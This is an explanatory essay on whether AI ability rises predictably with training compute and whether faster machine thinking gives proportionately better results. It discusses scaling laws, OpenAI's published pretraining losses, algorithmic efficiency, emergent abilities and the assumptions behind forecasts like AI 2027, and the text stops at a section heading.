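# Does intelligence scale predictably, and does faster thinking produce much better outcomes?

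## What are the two claims, and what rests on them?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have made their systems more capable partly by finding better methods and partly by using far more computation. Forecasts of where this leads often rest on two claims. The scaling claim is that ability rises smoothly and predictably with computation. The speed claim is that a mind that thinks faster gets correspondingly better results. If both are true, larger computing budgets lead to more capable machines that think much faster than people, and science, industry and AI research speed up to match. If either is false or only weakly true, the same budgets lead to slower, more ordinary progress.

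Each claim has a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest scaling claim is that a curve fitted to existing systems will also describe larger ones that nobody has built. The ambitious version adds that the gains stay large enough to matter, since an accurate curve can still be nearly flat. The modest speed claim is that faster thinking helps. The ambitious version is that it helps in proportion to the speedup, so a mind running ten times as fast achieves about ten times as much in a year.

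### From compute to results

Several steps lie between a computing budget and a result in the world. The first is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gives about 3 × 10^23 operations for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for its successor GPT-4, about 67 times as many. During the main stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece. A lower loss should bring higher measured ability, meaning better test scores. Higher scores should mean more success at whole tasks, such as repairing a fault in a large program. Success at tasks should then produce results that people care about, such as a working drug, a new theorem or a growing economy.

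Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer one question or do one task. A developer can increase it without training a new model.

Each link in the chain turns gains in one quantity into gains in the next at its own rate, and these rates compound. Suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a test score, and that every 10 points double the value of the work a model can do. Ten times the compute then doubles that value. But if the work depends mostly on something the test doesn't measure, 10 points might add only 2 percent. The scaling claim covers the links from compute to measured ability, and the speed claim covers the links from thinking to results. A forecast that runs from budgets to scientific revolutions needs both claims.

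### Diminishing returns and steady progress

Returns diminish when each additional unit of an input adds less than the one before. Two patterns of diminishing returns come up often in the study of AI.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. The formula is output = a × input^b, where a and b are constants. If b is 1, output is proportional to input. If b is one half, output grows as the square root of input, so doubling the output takes four times the input. If b is negative, output falls as input rises. Researchers look for this last pattern in a model's errors. For example, each tenfold increase in compute might cut the error by 10 percent, from 100 to 90 to 81 to 73.

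With logarithmic returns, multiplying the input by a fixed factor *adds* a fixed amount to the output. The table compares the patterns using invented numbers.

| Compute | Proportional output | Square-root power law | Logarithmic: 10 points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 80 |

In the last column, the returns to compute diminish severely. Going from 50 to 60 points takes 9 units of compute and going from 70 to 80 takes 900, so each unit adds a hundredth as much ability in the later step. But if compute grows tenfold every two years, ability rises by 10 points every two years, or 5 points a year, for as long as that growth lasts. Ability plotted against time is then a straight line, while ability plotted against compute is a curve that flattens quickly. The same results can therefore be accurately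 described as steady progress per year and as diminishing returns per unit of compute.

The steady rise in ability depends entirely on how compute grows. If compute took four years to grow tenfold, ability would rise by 2.5 points a year. If developers instead added the same 9 units every two years, ability would rise by 10 points, then 2.8, then 1.7.

Much of the disagreement about AI forecasts comes from reading the same facts in these two ways. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) draws on a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially over decades, while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad rightly counts this against the idea that machine intelligence will soon grow at an accelerating rate.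 It is also fairly good evidence for the modest scaling claim, since the worked example gives the same pattern.

How much intelligence appears to have grown also depends on the unit of measurement. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad points out that if intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept. On a logarithmic scale, the same growth is seven and a half tenfold steps, which sounds unremarkable, but both figures measure hardware rather than intelligence.

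### Four meanings of "more intelligence"

The speed claim is about faster thinking, but forecasters often conflate this with three other improvements. A mathematician might need ten days to find a certain proof. If she had the same thoughts faster, she might finish in one day. She might instead spend a hundred days thinking about the problem. Ten mathematicians might work on it at once. Or a better mathematician might see a route she would never have found. For an AI system, the counterparts are faster hardware, more test-time compute (usually a longer chain of thought, the intermediate text a reasoning model writes before it answers), more copies of the model, and a better model.

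The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew similar distinctions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot. Bostrom's scheme doesn't treat longer thinking separately, because a mind that runs ten times as fast can either finish in a tenth of the time or do ten times as much thinking before the same deadline. For AI models, it helps to separate speed from the amount of thinking, because a long chain of thought uses compute whether or not the answer comes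 sooner.

These improvements are poor substitutes for one another on many tasks. The guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person operating at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together would find it only a little sooner than one. Adding minds helps only when the task can be divided, and the minds must then spend effort communicating. Bostrom also lists physical advantages of digital minds, including components about ten million times faster than neurons. How fast a whole mind thinks also depends on how many operations each thought takes, and speed alone does not determine what the thinking achieves.

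The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already separated speed from quality in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster and "strong superhumanity" for something beyond that. He doubted that speed alone would turn the first into the second, and gave the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed. In an early use of the scaling claim, he also expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware had improved along a steady curve.

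### The intelligence explosion and the proportionality thesis

An older argument joins the two claims. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that people would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. They did not, but the argument does not depend on the date.

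It does depend on an assumption that Good left unstated and that the philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplied in *The Singularity*. His proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can build a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent again, the process keeps going. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and names three ways it could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Gains that keep halving like this never add up to more than about 21 percent.

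Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle, but he still finds the thesis plausible. He says that small differences in ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the first years of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it cannot show that returns stay high later. He adds that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both replies weaken the example, but they leave open whether the thesis is true over the range that matters. Chalmers needs it to hold only for some type of system and for a limited number of generations.

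Chalmers also writes that even if returns to intelligence diminish, a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would produce some of the same effects. The argument then depends more on the speed claim. He treats a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones, as logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion.

Chalmers gives two further cautions that apply to the whole chain from compute to results. First, for almost any scale on which intelligence explodes, there is another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it does not, so an argument about "proportionate" gains means little until someone says what the scale measures. Second, an explosion in one ability, such as programming, matters to the rest of the world only as far as other abilities rise with it. Chalmers expects enough of them to do so, but regards how many as an open question.

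### How *AI 2027* uses the two claims

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from 2025 until AI systems surpass humans at every task. Its treatment of 2025 and 2026 relies on the scaling claim. The AI Futures Project describes these years as "heavily informed by extrapolating straight lines" on compute, algorithms and test scores. To estimate when AI will take over coding, the scenario extends a trend in time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that a model completes with a stated probability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that the time horizon for coding doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doubling kept getting faster, models would by March 2027 be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take people years. The forecast therefore depends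 on the trend continuing to accelerate as well as staying smooth.

From 2027 the scenario rests mainly on the speed claim. In March of that year OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any human, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This makes its progress on algorithms four times as fast. A companion paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), explains why the gain is so much smaller than the increase in labour. Such a model might make coding about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and work out what they mean. The paper therefore estimates an overall speedup of five times.

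For a later stage, when AI does all the research, the paper prices speed, numbers and quality separately:

- Making every researcher 30 times as fast gives 7 times the progress. A researcher at that speed has only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought, which the paper guesses would cut progress per hour to 22 percent, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7.
- Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by a further 3.
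- Raising everyone to the level of the company's best researcher multiplies it by 2.5.
- A workforce of near-identical copies shares the same blind spots, which takes away perhaps half of the gain.

The total comes to about 26. So even this forecast, one of the more dramatic, contradicts the ambitious speed claim, because a thirtyfold gain in speed brings a sevenfold gain in progress. The forecast also depends on the figure being nearer 7 than 1.5, and the evidence for that is thin. That evidence includes an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, a Twitter poll and a survey of eight acquaintances at AI companies. Another method, multiplying separate guesses together, gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside as too high.

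Longer thinking has a different role in the story, where OpenBrain uses it to train better models. OpenBrain lets a model think for longer or runs many copies on a problem, which uses vastly more test-time compute but gives noticeably better answers. It then trains a new model to give answers of that quality straight away. If this works repeatedly, more thinking per problem leads to models that think better.

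In the scenario, faster research reaches the limit of possible improvements sooner but does not raise it. Suppose that the cost of training a model of GPT-4's ability halves every year, and that AI makes research 100 times faster. The cost then halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten halvings, the faster research runs out after the same number, which takes about 18 to 37 days.

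The forecasters have since changed their minds more about speed than about scaling. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) still extends METR's trend, but its median date for a superhuman coder is 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the earlier model. The date moved mainly because the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much partly automated research speeds up AI progress, and less because of new measurements of AI ability. But in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his own median for a closely related milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

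## Does prediction error fall smoothly as training grows?

The first link between a computing budget and real-world results is the relation between training compute and pretraining loss. This relation is regular enough that developers can forecast a large model's loss from much smaller models, as long as they keep the same training method. Loss changes far less regularly over calendar time. It can stay flat for years and then drop within months, because developers increase their budgets and improve their methods unevenly.

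### How developers measure prediction error

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its prediction error on a text, called the loss or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", in which a tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A token given a probability of 90 percent has a loss of 0.11, compared with 0.69 at 50 percent and 2.30 at 10 percent. Testers use held-out text, which was not in the training data, because a model can memorise the text it was trained on.

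No model can bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero. After "I really like", a writer might put "chocolate", "coffee" or "you", so even a perfect predictor would have to divide the probability among the possible next words. Its remaining loss is called the irreducible error. Only the rest, the reducible error, can shrink with more training.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in 2020. They trained many models on web text, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of text and in compute, provided that the other inputs were plentiful enough not to hold the model back. Some of these trends held over more than seven tenfold steps. The law for compute was

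L = (C_c / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, divided in the best way between a larger model and longer training, and C_c is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of 11 percent.

Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They varied the size of the model and the amount of text together and fitted the formula

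L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible error. The term A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from the limited training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

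Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, a loss of about 1.94. Chinchilla did better than Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with about the same compute but with four times as many parameters and much less text. The 2020 law had favoured models like Gopher, because it implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. The 2022 results implied that both should increase by a factor of about 3.2.

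### What it costs to halve the error

With the 2020 exponent, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

In the 2022 formula, error depends on how the developer divides compute between model size and text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on less text. If the developer always chooses the division that minimizes error, both reducible terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)) as compute C grows. The original coefficients give an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 = 0.154, so halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)).

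Those coefficients were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the formula to data points they recovered from one of DeepMind's charts. They found an irreducible error of about 1.82 and exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. With these values, halving the reducible error takes about 50 times the compute.

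| Fit | What halves | Exponent on compute | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | The whole loss | 0.050 | About 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | The reducible error | 0.154 | About 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | The reducible error | 0.178 | About 50 times |

The millionfold increase in compute is what the 2020 law requires to halve the total loss, while the 90-fold increase is what the 2022 formula requires to halve only the reducible part. The 2020 law has no term for irreducible error, so in theory the loss can fall to zero, though Kaplan and colleagues recognised that the trend would have to flatten somewhere because natural language is never fully predictable. Under the 2022 formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, because the loss cannot fall below 1.69. Halving the reducible part would lower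 the total from 1.94 to 1.81, a fall of about 6 percent. Under the 2020 law, a 6 percent fall takes only about four times the compute, so that law is the more optimistic one in this range, although the comparison is loose because the two teams used different text.

Each law comes from experiments that kept to one broad model design, one source of text and one training procedure, and varied only the quantities. Details of the procedure still affected the numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with the 2020 law to the earlier team's learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly a model changes during training. Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both results in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and traced the gap to other choices, such as leaving out the compute used by a model's last layer. These corrections changed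 the curve's slope and the best division of the budget, but the curve remained smooth.

A harder test is to forecast a model's loss before training it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a forecast. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible term to models that used the same method as GPT-4 and at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code. This is strong evidence for the modest scaling claim, at least for loss, but it covers only one model and one kind of text. The forecasters also knew the method and compute budget in advance, unlike outsiders forecasting the next five years.

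### OpenAI's published losses

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a similar kind of text (held-out code from OpenAI's codebase). These are base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Pachocki wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards, partly because he thinks certain abilities appear at certain levels of loss.

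GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and by 2026 the figure was below 0.8. The geometric mean probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to more than 45 percent. Small differences multiply over a passage, so a model with a loss of 0.80 gives a correct passage of 100 tokens about 60,000 times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

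The loss fell very unevenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. METR gives a range of about four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report.

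Progress along the first of those lines was also uneven. A fall of 0.022 a year comes to 0.07 or 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, and GPT-4 alone had improved on GPT-3.5 by about that much. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception. Losses began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The record is therefore closer to a sharp drop, a long plateau and a steep decline than to two steady rates.

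### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

A smooth scaling law can produce this kind of record. Suppose the irreducible error on some text is 0.50 and a company's model has a reducible error of 0.40, for a loss of 0.90. The company trains new models for three years without using more compute or better methods, and the loss stays at 0.90. In the fourth year it uses ten times the compute. With the original 2022 exponent, the reducible error falls to 0.28 and the loss to 0.78. The loss drops suddenly when plotted against date, even though all the models lie on the same curve of loss against compute.

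gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives an account of OpenAI's record along these lines. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw argues, while its research continued and its supply of computing hardware grew. It then solved the problem and applied everything at once. As evidence, gw cites a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that a model with the code name Spud brought together two years of research. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. gw doesn't claim that this account is certainly right, but considers it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. If it is correct, the rate since February is partly a company catching up, and extending that rate for several years would be a mistake.

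The other possibility is that researchers are now finding better methods more quickly, perhaps with the help of AI, in which case the curve could stay steep. There is less than a year of data after the bend, which is too little to tell a new trend from a burst, though Mowshowitz takes the figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

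Some of the bend may also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the published figures are adjusted for this. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 90. If the file has 100 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.90. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 90 longer tokens, the average rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the file just as well. An uncorrected change could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it could not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

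The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general improvement. Loss on one kind of text does not reliably predict loss on another, so Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark that measures it separately on 546 kinds of English text and code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested Ord's objection on 19 reasoning models with public weights. He calculated their base models' losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material, correcting for tokenizers, and found that the three sets of losses were strongly correlated. That makes the objection less worrying, but the models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and such large differences in size would produce a strong correlation almost by themselves. A single company could still have shifted its training towards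 code in 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small.

The most useful missing figure is each model's training compute. Raschka would like OpenAI's chart to show compute instead of dates. Extra compute would explain the whole fall in loss if the 2026 models lay on the earlier models' curve, while better methods or data would explain any additional drop below it. Losses on ordinary prose would show how much of the improvement is specific to code, and losses on several separate samples of code would show how much is noise.

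Without these figures, we can't even tell how large the improvement is. If the original 2022 exponent applies to code, a fall from 0.91 to 0.80 is equivalent to using about 8 times the compute if the irreducible error on this code is 0.50, and about 120 times if it is 0.70. The multiple is higher in the second case because the same fall removes a much larger share of the reducible error.

### Better methods and algorithmic efficiency

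Forecasters usually measure improvements in methods by how much they reduce the compute needed for a given result. If last year's method needs 10^25 operations to reach a certain level of performance and this year's needs 2 × 10^24, algorithmic efficiency has risen fivefold. A developer's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by this gain, or the amount the old method would have needed for the same result.

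In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. They based this on test results placed on a single scale, not on direct measurements of loss. If the same rate applied to loss, better methods alone would remove about a quarter of the reducible error each year and halve it in about two and a half years. An earlier estimate by Ho and a different group, based on the losses of language models, was a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year.

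Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of that 22,000-fold gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed individual improvements from small models to measure each one's effect. Combined with estimates from other research, these improvements accounted for a less than 100-fold gain. Most of the remainder came from methods whose benefit grows with compute. The largest was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. A transformer's loss falls with a steeper exponent than an LSTM's, so its advantage widens as models grow.

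A small difference in exponents has a large effect at large compute budgets. Suppose two methods do equally well at some small budget, and the reducible error falls with compute C as C^−0.12 for the old method and C^−0.15 for the new one. At 10,000 times that budget, the old method needs 10 times as much compute to match the new one. At 100 million times the budget, it needs 100 times as much. Someone who compared the methods only on the smallest models would miss the new method's advantage.

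Other methods help at large scale because they make large training runs possible. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of different years from 2019 to 2025. Because the training text varied, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests instead of by loss. With 10^19 operations of training compute, better data brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year. But Patel and Han argue that the newer designs are valuable mainly because they remove obstacles to very large runs, such as unstable training and running out of memory. Much research on model design has gone into this, and small experiments don't measure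 the benefit. They also suspect that careful selection of data matters less for larger models. GPT-4 used about two million times the compute of their largest runs, so their split between data and design may not hold for models of that size.

No single number for algorithmic efficiency is therefore correct at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, efficiency has risen 3.3-fold. But if the company ran the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods might need only 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The lower figure applies to a developer whose compute has stopped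 growing, and so to any forecast in which AI improves itself on fixed hardware.

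## Does prediction error tell us what a model can do?

Developers can forecast pretraining loss, but it is only a proxy for the skills people want from a model, such as arithmetic, programming or proving new theorems. Each skill affects a small share of the tokens in ordinary text. Because loss averages over every token, it can fall smoothly while a particular skill appears late, suddenly or not at all.

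### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes abilities that appear suddenly. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could forecast it by extending the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then their scores rose steeply. On MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, no model beat guessing until Google's PaLM, which was trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

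Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring rules produce most of these jumps. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and the examiner gives credit only if all ten are right.

| Accuracy per token | Tokens right, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
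|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter, but the score rises more than eightfold.

By the same arithmetic, a smooth scaling law for loss can produce a jump in accuracy. If a model's average loss per token on a ten-token answer is L, its chance of producing the whole answer is e^(−10L). Suppose that every hundredfold increase in compute halves L. As L falls from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.03 percent to 2, 14, 37 and 61 percent. The first of these models would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions.

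Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of marking whole answers, scores improved smoothly with model size. When they marked whole answers but used much larger tests, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two strict scoring rules. They also produced apparent emergence in image models just by choosing a strict enough rule.

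So a score can jump without any sudden change inside the model. The jump may still matter a lot to users. Wei replied in a 2023 blog post that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is not much use. Similarly, a program with one wrong token may not run. The explanation also accounts for jumps only after they have been seen. To forecast one, a developer would need to know how quickly loss will fall on the answers to that task, and the average loss on general text does not show this. The jump on MMLU needs some other explanation, because its answers are single letters and errors cannot compound over several tokens.

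### Forecasting test scores from compute

Some forecasts of test scores have worked well. Besides predicting GPT-4's loss, OpenAI predicted its pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The average of −ln(pass rate) fell as a power law in compute, and the extended curve came close to GPT-4's result. The ten-token example has the same form, since −ln(score) equals 10L. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also says that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

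Meta forecast the test accuracy of the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) in two steps. It first used small models to predict the large model's loss on the correct answers, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy. On a set of school science questions, the forecast extrapolated across a roughly 10,000-fold increase in compute and only slightly underestimated the model's accuracy.

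In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and another group of colleagues asked why such successes are uncommon. They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests and examined each step of the scoring. The scoring starts with the log probability that the model gives the correct answer, which tracks compute closely. The researchers then converted this into a probability, compared it with the probabilities of the other listed answers, and marked the question right or wrong. Each of these steps weakened the relationship with compute.

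Prediction error is hard to translate into accuracy mostly because accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. Suppose moving to a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.02 to 0.10. If the most probable wrong option rises from 0.01 to 0.12, the model predicts the correct option better but now gets the question wrong. If that wrong option stays at 0.01, the model still gets the question right. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers as well as that of the correct one, and the probabilities of wrong answers do not follow a simple curve as models grow.

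In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed existing results on 46 tasks to see how often forecasts for single tasks would succeed. In only 39 percent of the tasks did accuracy follow a regular trend as loss fell. In the rest, scores got worse as loss fell, moved up and down, jumped, or showed no trend distinguishable from noise. Small changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on a different collection of text, could change the pattern or which training data looked better.

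Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, published in December 2025. They fitted accuracy directly to compute, using a formula in which −ln(accuracy) falls as a power law. When the ratio of training tokens to parameters was fixed, the formula accurately described results on several popular tests. It also extrapolated better than the two-step method, in which errors in predicting loss carry over into the predicted accuracy. The largest models had 17 billion parameters and the longest runs used 350 billion tokens, so no run needed more than about 4 × 10^22 operations, roughly a five-hundredth of the figure that *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4.

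In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues asked what the best score is that a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute, using the post-training methods available at the time. From about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones, they estimated the score that only the strongest models reach at each level of compute. Curves fitted to earlier generations of models mostly still described the best scores of later ones. The exception was mathematical reasoning, where the best attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising.

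Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed data from Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had reported in 2024 that loss reliably predicts test error. Gadre and colleagues had averaged over 17 tasks on which small models already did clearly better than guessing, and averaging hides tasks that go against the overall trend. Lourie and colleagues looked at all 46 tasks individually. Both results can be right, but a forecaster who cares about one specific ability, such as finding security flaws, should expect a less reliable forecast.

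The choice of models matters too. Krajewski and colleagues trained their own, using one design and two mixtures of text, which removes most of the reasons why two models with equal compute might differ. Zhang and colleagues used models from many developers and found a regular curve only in the best scores, not in the typical ones. Their exception for mathematics also suggests that training after pretraining matters. Developers have put great effort into reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, where a computer can check the answers, and a count of pretraining compute leaves this out. The evidence for the modest scaling claim is therefore good for broad averages within one training method, but much weaker for single abilities across several years of changing methods.

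### Do abilities arrive at set levels of loss?

Pachocki's case for loss as a shared safety measure depends partly on the stronger claim that particular levels of loss correspond to particular abilities. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports his view that a model with a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's code began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further transformative abilities should follow at about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in five or six months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take about three years.

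Under controlled conditions, there is some support for thresholds of this kind. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). All used the same text, tokenizer and basic design. Models with the same loss got about the same test scores, whatever their size. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. On multiple-choice questions the threshold remained even when Du and colleagues used smoother scoring rules, so strict marking cannot be the whole explanation for emergence. (Their 2.2 and OpenAI's 0.76 come from different text, so nobody can compare the two numbers.)

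OpenAI's evidence is weaker. In a post that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki matched a loss of 0.76 to mathematics after the results were known. Newer models have usually also had more reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and comparing one company's models cannot separate their effects from that of loss. "Transformative" is also too vague for the next prediction to be clearly wrong. A much better test would be a list of specific problems that a model at 0.70 should solve and a model at 0.76 should not.

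### Equal loss and unequal ability

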